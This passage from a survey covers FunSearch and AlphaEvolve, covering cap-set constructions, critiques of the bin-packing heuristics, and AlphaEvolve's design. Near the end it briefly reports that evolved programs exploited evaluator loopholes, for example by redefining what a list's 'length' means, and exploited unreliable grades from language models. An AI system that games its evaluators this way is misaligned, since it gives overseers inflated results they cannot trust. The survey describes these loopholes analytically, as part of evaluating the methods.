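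The researchers deduced from this that rotating the three entries within a group doesn't change a vector's priority. For example, a vector with 0, 1, 2 in positions 0, 4 and 8 has the same priority as an otherwise identical vector with 2, 0, 1 there. The skeleton could still accept one vector and then reject its rotated copy for conflicting with something already chosen, so the researchers had to check the finished set itself, and they found that it had the same symmetry.

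The researchers then guessed that large symmetric sets also exist in other dimensions. They rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only symmetric sets, and quickly found complete ones for n = 3, 6, 9 and 12 with every possible w below n. The restriction makes the search much smaller. Up to rotation, only seven triples of entries can appear in a group, so a vector of 24 entries becomes a string of eight symbols. That leaves 7⁸ ≈ 5.8 million strings to search instead of 3²⁴ ≈ 282 billion vectors.

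FunSearch failed to find I(15, 10) without the restriction, but with it found that set and the two larger incomplete ones. The program was clearly instructive, since reading it led to a further result, though people supplied the deduction, the check, the guess and the new skeleton.

FunSearch's own contribution at the later stage is harder to determine. For comparison, the team ran 1,024 copies of a modern SAT solver for at least 50 hours each. The solver found I(11, 7) using constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, but it did not find I(12, 7), which FunSearch found unaided. The published comparison doesn't include a run in which the solver was also given the symmetry, so it can't separate the benefit of the smaller search space from that of searching through programs.

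Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of complete I(12, 7) sets are symmetric, yet all three complete sets found in five unrestricted runs were. They attribute this to a bias toward compact programs and to the model's training on human code. That seems plausible, because a short loop that treats many positions alike will tend to produce a symmetric set.

### Reflections in the 512-point set

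The researchers also simplified the 512-point set by hand, relying on the list of points as much as on the program. The points were listed in order of priority. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no natural order, so these groups would have been harder to spot in a shuffled list.

The set contains half of the 256 vectors without a zero. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code, which repeatedly tests whether the entries at positions 1 and 7 are equal, and likewise 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. They called each match a *reflection* and found that the zero-free vectors in the set are exactly those with at least two reflections. This rule selects half of the zero-free vectors because each pair matches half the time, so two or three matches are as likely as none or one.

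Reflections helped with the other groups but weren't enough, so the researchers studied the points further and added explicit lists of allowed placements. Vectors with four non-zero entries have 24 allowed placements for those entries, and vectors with five have eight for their three zeros. The final program builds the set directly from four families of 128 points, without priorities or a greedy step.

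That program is readable, but the lists in it still have no general explanation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noted that its construction strongly resembles the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions. They could also describe the Hill cap using zero-free vectors chosen by reflections and a list of allowed placements. They suggested that this resemblance could lead to constructions in higher dimensions, but did not report a new one.

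The program behind the best bound, 2.2202, is less well understood. The supplement prints it with unused lines removed and some variables renamed for readability. The program contains terms such as 0.95 raised to the number of "violations", and the team does not explain why they work.

### Ernest Davis's review

Google DeepMind (2023) announced the first discoveries in open mathematical problems made with language models. Scientific American ran the story under a grander headline, *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem*. In *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the paper clever but said that the company had oversold it in its publicity.

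Ernest Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, objects in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the language model is never told what problem it is working on. Even a machine that could prove the exact value of C would have no chance to do so in the model's position. This slightly overstates the case, because the one-line description in the prompt mentions cap sets.

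Davis considers the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project. He notes that it depended on readable code and could not have happened with an opaque neural network. He gives 99.99% of the credit to Ellenberg, who was on the FunSearch team as well as being a leading expert on cap sets. (The paper itself says only that "we" noticed the pattern.)

Davis is also sceptical of the team's explanation that FunSearch favours objects with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning objects that a very short program can output. Given enough time, about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. If shortness alone mattered, FunSearch should have returned something like that. FunSearch's time limit would rule out such a program, so a weaker explanation could still be right, that the search favours programs that are both short and fast.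 Davis's complaint that the paper doesn't list the problems the team tried without success is harder to answer.

He gives FunSearch more credit for its efficiency. According to figures he obtained from the team, its best run on I(15, 10) started 1,161 vectors short of the complete set. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the language model and 75 short after 88,548. The version with random mutations needed more than a million programs to get within 800 vectors of it.

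Davis asked whether the team had tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Alhussein Fawzi, the paper's corresponding author, replied that they had first used it to search directly for the mathematical objects, but it scaled badly, and that they had not tried it on programs.

Davis concluded that FunSearch was among the most niche and least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics. That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) counted thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, had worked, compared with four for FunSearch. His point about who found the symmetry still holds.

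### FunSearch as a tool for mathematicians

In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released a version of FunSearch for mathematicians without training in machine learning or access to large computers. The user edits a short piece of Python and chooses a commercial or open language model.

Ellenberg and colleagues tested seven models on cap sets in eight dimensions, with eight runs each, at a cost of 50 cents to $20 per run. Average results ranged from 348 points to 390, which was the average for a model that cost 50 cents per run. The $20 model averaged 388. The best runs reached 448 points, a size mathematicians can get without a search by taking the product of the 112-point set in six dimensions and the four-point set in two. Ellenberg and colleagues warn that models trained after 2023 may have seen the record-breaking program,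 but none of the models tested reproduced its 512-point set.

These runs were far smaller than the original ones, but spending more on a single run did not help. On cap sets, eight short runs of one model, costing $4 in total, reached 379 points, while two long runs at $25 each reached 370 and 349. Ellenberg and colleagues recommend many short searches and suspect that the model's own earlier choices, which keep reappearing in the prompt, influence it too strongly. The evidence is limited because there were only two long runs per problem, and on another problem one long run tied with the best short one.

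The no-isosceles problem asks for as many points as possible on an ordinary n × n grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Functions evolved on a 9 × 9 grid also beat random priorities on much larger grids, and a map of the priorities showed that the functions favoured points near the edge. Ellenberg and colleagues then found a reason. Three points form an isosceles triangle when a certain quadratic expression in their distances equals zero, which is less likely when the distances are large. They say this hadn't occurred to them before they saw the output. The idea came from looking at where the points lay, and other machine-learning methods had produced the same pattern, so it didn't depend on being able to read the code.

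To test whether the functions had captured anything else, the researchers joined the opposite sides of the grid so that it had no edge. The advantage over random priorities shrank but did not disappear, and they couldn't explain the remaining advantage.

Small changes to the skeleton had a large effect. When the skeleton started from a full grid and removed points, the evolved functions did worse than random removal. Imposing mirror symmetry raised the best result on a 32 × 32 grid from 46 points to 52, against a known maximum of 56.

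Davis was surprised that FunSearch fixes all its priorities in advance, and suggested letting the priority function see which points the skeleton had already chosen. Ellenberg and colleagues tried this on the triangle problem and got worse results, and the original team had found no benefit from it on cap sets. Such a function is more flexible in principle, but it may be harder to evolve.

### The lower bound since 2023

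Zhai and colleagues (2025) first improved the bound in *X-evolve*, using another search guided by a language model and keeping the restriction to symmetric sets. They found an incomplete set of 1,270,863 vectors in A(27, 19), which raises the bound to 2.2203. They also report diminishing returns, with the bound rising by 0.0002 when the vectors grew from 21 entries to 24 and by 0.0001 from 24 to 27.

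The larger advances of 2026 came from new constructions. The mathematician Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175. In a November 2026 preprint, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu claims to prove that C is greater than 2.2292. This would exceed FunSearch's best bound by 0.0090, about four times what FunSearch had added.

Earlier constructions required building blocks that were free of lines. Lu uses seven-dimensional blocks that may contain lines, which leaves room for more points. An outer code ensures that any three points on a line come from the same recipe. Lu fills the remaining free coordinates from a cap set, so the three points have to coincide. The outer code consists of closed walks of 14 steps, built from a known family of 352 subsets of a 14-element set.

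The number of points that fit into the free coordinates depends on the best known value of C, so each new bound can go back into the calculation to give a slightly better one. Lu repeats this nine times. The final step is a computer enumeration with exact integer comparisons. Lu is an independent researcher working alone, and the result needs outside confirmation, whereas FunSearch's bound of 2.2202 was peer-reviewed at *Nature*.

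## 2023–2026: bin-packing heuristics and later tests of them

The other main problem in the FunSearch paper, besides cap sets, was online bin packing. The result there is the program itself, which has to work on items that nobody has seen yet. With a cap set, the quality of the program no longer matters once someone has checked the set.

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. The bins might be lengths of steel to cut or machines in a computing cluster. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one arrives, with no knowledge of later items.

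People mostly use two simple rules. *First fit* puts each item in the earliest-opened bin that has room. *Best fit* puts it in the fullest bin that has room. Suppose the capacity is 10 and the items are 5, 7, 3 and 5. Both rules put the 5 and the 7 in separate bins. First fit then puts the 3 with the 5, so the last item needs a third bin. Best fit puts the 3 with the 7, so the last 5 joins the first one and both bins are exactly full.

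### How FunSearch trained and tested its rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a skeleton that passes each arriving item to a function called `heuristic`, along with the free space in every bin that can hold it. The function scores each bin, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from best fit. Because the candidate bins include empty ones, an evolved rule can open a new bin even when the item fits in one already in use, which first fit and best fit never do.

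The evaluator rejects invalid packings and counts the bins exactly, so false acceptance is unlikely. But the bin count on a few generated streams of items is only a proxy for performance on the streams the user will face later, and those few streams may be too narrow a test.

The researchers used two kinds of item stream. One was modelled on the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems, and had bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. FunSearch trained on 20 generated streams of 120 items each. The researchers then chose the program that did best on 20 further streams of 250 items each and tested it on the library's own sets, OR1 to OR4.

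The other kind draws item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve similar to the distribution of job sizes in many real scheduling problems. Each bin has a capacity of 100, and a typical item has a size of about 40. FunSearch trained on only five streams of 5,000 items of this kind.

The scores below are the percentage by which a heuristic's bin count exceeds a lower bound on the number of bins needed when all the items are known in advance.

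| Test set | Items per stream | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The advantage of FunSearch's rule over best fit grows with the length of the stream. On OR1 a packing takes about 50 bins, so the rule saves roughly a quarter of a bin per stream. On Weibull 100k, which is a single stream, a perfect packing would need about 40,000 bins. Best fit exceeds that by about 1,500 bins, and FunSearch's rule by about a dozen.

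These results were also much easier to reproduce than the 512-point cap set. FunSearch beat best fit in all ten repeat runs on the Weibull problem, with an average excess of 0.44% on the 10,000-item streams. To prevent one way heuristics could fail on longer streams, the researchers excluded any function that explicitly used the number of bins.

Several of the evolved rules use the tightest bin only if the item fills it almost completely, and otherwise choose a bin with plenty of room left. In the OR-Library streams no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled. The evolved rules tend to avoid the unusable gaps that best fit leaves.

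### A short rule worked by hand

The FunSearch paper prints one of these rules in full. It is not the rule behind the OR-Library scores in the table, but it is short enough to work through on paper. For an item of size s and a bin with free space b, it computes

score = 1000 − b·(b − s)

It then changes the score of the tightest bin only, multiplying it by s and subtracting (b − s)⁴.

Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when two part-filled bins have free spaces of 32 and 60. The tighter bin's score starts at 1000 − 32·2 = 936. Multiplying by the item size, 30, gives 28,080, and subtracting the fourth power of the gap, 2⁴, leaves 28,064. The roomier bin scores 1000 − 60·30 = −800, so the item goes into the tighter bin. If the tighter bin has 42 free instead, its score is 496·30 − 12⁴ = −5,856, and the item goes into the roomier bin. Best fit would have chosen the tighter bin and left a gap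 of 12, which is too small for any item in these streams.

Multiplying every item size and the bin capacity by ten does not change the problem, just as switching from centimetres to millimetres would not.

| Item | Tightest bin | Its score | Roomier bin | Its score | Empty bin's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 free | 28,064 | 60 free | −800 | −17,000 | 32 |
| 30 | 42 free | −5,856 | 60 free | −800 | −17,000 | 60 |
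| 300 | 320 free | −1,780,000 | 600 free | −179,000 | −1,799,000 | 600 |

The last row multiplies all sizes in the first row by ten, yet the rule now rejects the tight fit. This happens because b·(b − s) grows a hundredfold while the constant 1000 stays the same. The tightest bin's starting score becomes negative, so multiplying it by the item size penalizes that bin instead of rewarding it.

Anyone who can program can follow these few lines, which the researchers commented by hand. The comments explain each step but omit that the rule depends on the unit of measurement. The tests could not have exposed this either, because every training, validation and test stream of this kind had a capacity of 150. A user who knows about the problem can easily fix it by rescaling the sizes to a capacity of 150 before calling the function.

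### Evolution of Heuristics

In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tried to find packing rules with far fewer calls to a language model. Their method, developed independently of FunSearch, stores each rule as code along with a "thought", a sentence or two describing the idea. The model writes the thought first and then the code to match.

The model generates new rules from five fixed prompts. Two of them show it several parent rules. One asks for a rule as different from the parents as possible, and the other asks the model to identify their common idea and build a new rule on it. The other three prompts each start from a single parent. One asks for a modification, another for different parameter values, and the last for a simpler version with the redundant parts removed. The last prompt serves the same purpose as parsimony pressure, but uses an instruction instead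 of a penalty.

The method used the same five Weibull training streams as FunSearch and ran for 20 generations with 20 rules in the population. It needed about 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5, while FunSearch needed about a million queries. In three runs on streams of 5,000 items, the average excess was 0.66%, compared with 2.57% for a version that kept only the code.

Liu and colleagues also varied the capacity, which the FunSearch team had not done. These are the results for streams of 1,000 items.

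| Capacity | Best fit | FunSearch's Weibull rule | Evolution of Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% |
| 300 | 4.48% | 4.93% | 2.18% |
| 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% |

Best fit's results hardly change, which suggests that the item sizes grew along with the capacity. FunSearch's rule gets steadily worse and falls behind best fit at 300. On streams of 5,000 items it also gets worse, from 0.80% to 1.47%, but stays far ahead of best fit.

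The winning rule from Evolution of Heuristics looks forbidding at first. If g = b − s is the gap that the item would leave, the published code simplifies to

score = b / ((eᵍ + 0.7)·eᵍ) + s·√g / b + 0.3

with 0.8 in place of 0.3 when the gap is more than three times the item. The accompanying thought lists the ingredients (a utilisation ratio, an adjustment, a decaying exponential) without saying why they should work together. One comment in the code is simply wrong. It describes the adjustment as a penalty on large bins, but the bin with the highest score wins and the code adds the larger number to the roomier bins, so it favours them.

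The algebra explains this rule better than the thought does. The first term is large for a perfect fit and almost zero by a gap of 3. The second is highest when b = 2s, which would leave room for another item of the same size. With a capacity of 100 and an item of 40, an empty bin scores about 3.40. A part-filled bin scores higher than that if the gap would be 0 or 1, lower if it would be 2 to 26, and higher again from 27 upwards. So this rule, too, accepts very tight fits and opens a new bin to avoid mediocre ones. Based on the second term alone, the upper cutoff is a gap of s² / (C − s), where C is the capacity. This cutoff scales in proportion to the item and bin sizes, which probably helps explain why the results barely change with capacity.

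### Tests on other workloads

All these tests changed the stream length or the bin capacity but kept the shape of the distribution used to train the rule. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 streams from 12 data sets. Some sets came from research on offline packing, so the team shuffled the items first.

Best fit came first overall, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and was beaten on only two of the 12 sets. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every set, with an average of 113.21% more bins than the lower bound. It did badly even on a set of Weibull streams whose parameters differed from those in training.

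FunSearch's best OR-Library rule, the one behind the 5.30% on OR1, came second overall. It scores each bin by the gap the item would leave: 4 for a gap of at most 2, then 3, 2 and 1 for gaps up to 3, 5 and 7, slightly less than 0.99 for gaps up to 21, and 0.99 for anything larger. Sim and colleagues count it as the one evolved rule that generalises, but the code suggests that it does so by turning into first fit on most of the data sets. Most have capacities of 1,000 or more, some above a million, so nearly every gap exceeds 21 and nearly every bin ties at 0.99. The skeleton then takes the first of the tied bins, as first fit would.

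The short rule worked through above, by contrast, won outright on one data set, with bin capacities between 100 and 150, but finished in the bottom half overall. Sim and colleagues attribute its uneven results to differences in the distribution of item sizes. The arithmetic on the constant 1000 suggests that bin capacity also matters.

They then evolved 100 streams to suit each rule, except for one hand-designed rule for which they found none. All item sizes in these streams were between 20 and 100. On streams evolved for other rules, the short rule came within 1% of the winning rule 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the threshold rule and 12% for best fit. So the rules that FunSearch evolved for the OR-Library generalize to awkward orderings of items within the size range used in training.

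Sim and colleagues also tuned the constants in the evolved rules, with little effect, and concluded that the rules were too specialised for tuning to help. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they tuned each rule on streams from its original distribution. It shows that evolution had already found good constants for that distribution, but it didn't test whether new constants would adapt a rule to a different workload.

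### What two specialists made of the rules

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025), who both study scheduling, tried to work out why the evolved rules succeed. They then asked whether an expert who read the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit.

The answer was more or less yes for the threshold rule. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, the rule chooses one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it chooses the first bin where the gap would be more than 21. It never leaves a gap between 7 and 21, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. Five of the rule's eleven branches can be removed without changing its behaviour. This is a small case of bloat, and it survived even though the FunSearch team had removed unused lines before publication.

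A bin with a gap under 20 can take no more items, so closing bins only when they are nearly full wastes less space. The rule keeps more bins open for suitable items that may arrive later, and best fit does better on streams of fewer than about 90 items.

The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. It is only three lines long. The first computes

f = (b − C)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

where C is the largest free space on the list, in practice that of an empty bin. The second line reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. The third subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

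This last step makes the decision depend on the order of the bins. For example, an item of size 40 might arrive when three bins have 50, 80 and 100 free, the last one being empty. After the second line their scores are −64.1, −14.1 and −6.4. After the third they are −64.1, 50.0 and 7.7, so the item goes into the bin with 80 free. If the first two bins swap places, the final scores are −14.1 for the bin with 80 free, −50.0 for the one with 50 and 57.7 for the empty one, so the rule opens a new bin even though the available space is the same.

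Herrmann and Pallez could get no further than this line by reading the code. They then experimented, comparing the rule's decisions item by item with those of *worst fit*, which always chooses the emptiest bin already in use. After several attempts they reached an approximate description: the rule uses a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise it uses the emptiest part-filled bin if that would leave more than about 20 units free, and otherwise it opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code. They point out that they could have studied a black box in the same way, and describe such rules as readable but largely opaque even to experts.

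They also judged the winning rule from Evolution of Heuristics hard to explain. That seems a little harsh, since a few lines of algebra explain much of it, though the bonus for small items does make it harder to explain.

#### The two-threshold rule

Behind all three evolved rules, Herrmann and Pallez saw one principle, and they wrote it as a family of rules with two parameters, a and b (here b is a threshold, not the free space):

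1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a somewhere, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise use a bin that would keep at least b free, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

On the OR-Library distribution, with a = 5 and b = 24, the first-fit version used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's threshold rule and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the Weibull distribution, with a = 1 and b = 21, the worst-fit version beat FunSearch's rule by 0.12%, the Evolution of Heuristics rule by 0.15% and best fit by 3.39%. The experiments, including tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop.

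The two-threshold rule's margins over the evolved rules are small, especially on the Weibull streams. It also did better on several other uniform and Weibull distributions, but Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of a and b for each one, while the evolved rules kept their old constants. They acknowledge that their rule is just as specialised as the evolved ones once its parameters are fixed. If every item were smaller than b, the rule would leave space unused in bin after bin. With a = 5, b = 24 and a capacity of 150, it could then need up to 19% more bins than the optimum.

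The new rule is an idea that someone can state in three lines, adjust to another workload and reason about. Whether the evolved programs deserve credit for it is debatable. Herrmann and Pallez say that the pattern came from watching how the rules behaved, and that the programs contributed optimisation but no new concept. This is convincing for the Weibull rule. But the cutoffs at 7 and 21 are explicit in the threshold rule, and the two-threshold rule is close to a cleaned-up copy of it, so the threshold rule is instructive by the definition used here. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that it may have helped to know beforehand that best fit could be beaten.

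They also object that the problem was new. They found no earlier research on packing items from these two distributions, so the evolved rules had beaten general-purpose methods on a problem that no specialist had tried to solve. They argue that this undercuts the claim that FunSearch had made discoveries on established open problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues made that claim about cap sets, though, and presented bin packing as an improvement on widely used baselines. The improvement is real, but best fit was a weak baseline because it makes no use of the distribution, while the evolved rules could adapt to it.

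### Rules for one workload

A specialised rule may be what the user wants. A company that packs the same kind of jobs every day gains nothing from a rule that also works on other people's jobs, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected automatically tailored algorithms to become common. The job-scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve later produced for Google's data centres is one example. If the bins are servers, saving 1,500 of them would easily repay a search that costs about $1,000. Sim and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off and ask researchers to measure it, and Herrmann and Pallez agree that tailored rules can be useful in specific applications.

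The defence depends on the workload staying the same. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it changes. Liu had also led the work on Evolution of Heuristics. They evolved rules on five Weibull streams with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and tested them on 60 data sets covering five other distributions. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, the rule from Evolution of Heuristics had an average excess of 4.78%, against 1.95% for best fit. It did worse than best fit on four of the five distributions and better on the lognormal, so a better model had evidently not solved the problem.

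Their remedy is to make the evaluator's tests harder as the search goes on. Every five generations, an evolutionary search without a language model looks for the distribution of item sizes on which the current best rule does worst, within a set distance of the training data. The evaluator adds a stream with that distribution to its tests and scores the whole population again. The resulting rule had an average excess of 1.67% in the same comparison. It beat best fit in nine of the twelve combinations of stream length and bin capacity, and lost narrowly in three of the four combinations with streams of 1,000 items.

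However, the result depends on how far the search for bad cases may stray from the training data. Of the four distances the team tried, one gave clearly better results than best fit, one matched it and two gave worse results. A user who doesn't know how the workload will change has no obvious way to choose the right distance in advance.

Papers from 2026 vary in how broadly they test their heuristics. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) evolves hard cases alongside the rules and reports results on several public families of problems and more than one order of arrival. *EPOCH* (2026) still draws its packing items from a Weibull distribution. *POETS* (2026) trains on Weibull streams of 5,000 items and describes streams of 10,000 as out of distribution, although only their length differs.

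## May 2025: the design of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch rewrote one short function at a time and gave its language model little information about the problem beyond earlier versions of that function. On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a successor that edits whole files and gives the model far more information. The company had already used it to schedule jobs in its data centres and to speed up the training of its Gemini models. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the design.

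### One round of the search

The user puts special comments above and below each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code is the skeleton. The starting code has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, which returns one or more named scores, and higher scores are always better.

Each round starts with a prompt that contains the program to improve, some earlier programs and their scores. In an example from the white paper, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier version with an accuracy of 79.6%, the current one with 86.2%, and an instruction to suggest a new idea. The model replies with a few sentences of reasoning, followed by changes that increase the network's main building blocks from three to six and switch to a different training method.

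The model writes these changes as search-and-replace edits. For each edit, it quotes a passage of the current program exactly and gives its replacement, so it doesn't have to copy out hundreds of unchanged lines. For short programs, the user can ask for a full rewrite instead.

Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also supply alternative wordings, and AlphaEvolve picks among them at random to make the suggestions more varied. The model can write some of the instructions too, and AlphaEvolve evolves these *meta prompts* in a separate database.

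At launch, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and supplied most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally supplied better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) later compared a cheap model with an expensive one on a fairly easy problem in analysis. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but each token cost 15 to 30 times less, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Some runs with only expensive models did worse than mixed runs, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

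The evaluator can test each new program in stages, from easy cases to hard ones, and drop it as soon as it does badly. Suppose a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes 100 minutes, and 90% of programs fail the quick test. The average time per program then falls from 100 minutes to 11. But a program that does badly on the easy cases never reaches the hard ones, even if it would have done well there.

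AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of ideas.

### The database

AlphaEvolve stores the programs in a database that combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015. The robot experiment described earlier used MAP-Elites to sort robots by height, width and mass. The database might sort programs by length and complexity, the two examples that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives.

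Suppose a 40-line program scores 90 and a 300-line program scores 95. A search that kept only the best program would discard the short one. In MAP-Elites the two occupy different cells, so both survive, and the short one may later lead to a program better than either. Islands also preserve variety, but they don't separate programs by features such as length.

Novikov and colleagues describe the database in a single paragraph. They don't say which features define the cells or give a formula for choosing parents, so readers can't reconstruct the database as they can FunSearch's.

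### Differences from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues summarise the differences as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
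| Effect of larger models | No benefit | Better results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Also background, instructions and results |
| Scores | One | Several |

Davis doubted the second row. FunSearch's model could already write code in more than 20 languages, and he saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had been run on anything but Python. He seems to have overlooked two of the engineering applications, in which AlphaEvolve edited a chip circuit written in the hardware language Verilog and code generated by a compiler.

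He found the drop from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands remarkable and wanted to know how the team had achieved it. Better models and fuller prompts probably account for some of it, but AlphaEvolve also does more computing per sample, so a run with far fewer samples doesn't necessarily use less computing overall. At 30 seconds each, FunSearch's limit for cap sets, a million programs take about 8,300 processor-hours. Five thousand AlphaEvolve programs take about 1,400 processor-hours at 1,000 seconds each, but 500,000 at 100 hours each, an evaluation time that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible.

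### Choosing what to evolve

When the user wants a mathematical object, AlphaEvolve can evolve the object itself, a program that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. The *kissing number* problem, for example, asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In two dimensions, the answer is six. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

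The object is a list of 593 sphere centers with 11 coordinates each, or 6,523 numbers. A constructor program would compute these numbers from a rule. A search program would start from some arrangement and move the spheres around until they stopped overlapping.

Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructor programs suit highly symmetric objects, which short code can describe, and that search programs suit irregular ones. Georgiev and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer search programs. Calls to a language model are slow, so a search that gets only one object from each call can't try many, whereas a single search program can test millions of objects before the next call. They learned this on their first problem, where they got poor results by asking AlphaEvolve for the object directly.

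To score a search program for kissing numbers, the evaluator fixes the number of spheres and adds up their overlaps:

L = Σ max(0, 2 − dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Seven coins spaced evenly around an eighth have neighbouring centres about 1.74 apart, so L ≈ 7 × 0.264 ≈ 1.85. No arrangement of seven coins brings L to zero. In higher dimensions, rounding errors may also keep the computer from reaching exactly zero, so L is a proxy score. Once L falls below about 10⁻²⁰, a separate mathematical argument can show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

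### Chains of search programs

AlphaEvolve gives each new search program the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve that object. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds.

For example, program A might start from a random arrangement and cut the total overlap from 50 to 2. Program B starts from A's arrangement and reaches 0.001, and program C starts from B's and gets below 10⁻²⁰. C gets the best score, but A removed most of the overlap, and C might make no progress from a random arrangement, so the scores don't show which program is the better searcher in general. In practice, early programs tend to be good at large, rough improvements and later ones at fine adjustments.

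This makes the results harder to understand than FunSearch's cap sets. Running FunSearch's `priority` function in its skeleton reproduces the cap set, and the researchers found the symmetry by reading such a function. The 593-sphere result is the list of numbers, which none of A, B and C describes. C only describes how to move spheres that are already almost in place. A programmer might understand every line of the three programs and still not know why 593 spheres fit.

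Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the search process may become harder to interpret, but point out that mathematicians can still study the objects it finds. How much this helps depends on the object. For one inequality, the best result was a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that the team had trouble plotting it. For another problem, the objects gave Terence Tao, a member of the team, the idea for a new paper. To find a general pattern, the team used *generalizer mode*, in which AlphaEvolve evolves a single program that has to work for many sizes of the problem. This is harder, but the program then has to contain a rule that covers all of those sizes.

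The code can also be too long to read. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. A run could produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly judged progress from the score chart, the objects and pictures of them.

### Grades written by a language model

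Some properties are hard to score with ordinary code. Novikov and colleagues give simplicity as an example. AlphaEvolve can prompt a language model to grade each program for such a property, then either add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail.

A model's grade can turn an unscored property into a scored one, but only if the user thinks to ask for it. The engineers who forgot to limit the thickness of the evolved lens are unlikely to have asked for a grade on thickness. The grade is also another proxy score. The model may rate a program as simple when it is not, and the search will favour programs that exploit such mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that their searches exploited.

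A grade also can't turn a faulty evaluator into an exact checker. A model that reads the code might spot or miss a trick like the one a participant described to Bäuerle and colleagues, where the program defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Their version of AlphaEvolve used a language model to check each set-up for known loopholes before the run began. This caught many of the common ones, but the search still often found others. A grade also doesn't supply the extra test cases that a narrow test needs.

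### What the ablations tested

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed one at a time (an *ablation*) on the kissing number problem and on tensor decomposition, which means splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible. Each piece corresponds to one multiplication in a method for multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications.

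| Part removed | What the weaker version did | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Always gave the model the original program | Both |
| Context | Left the background on the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Meta prompts | Used no instructions written by the model | Tensor decomposition |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the loss function, which measures the error | Tensor decomposition |
| Larger model | Used a single small model | Tensor decomposition |

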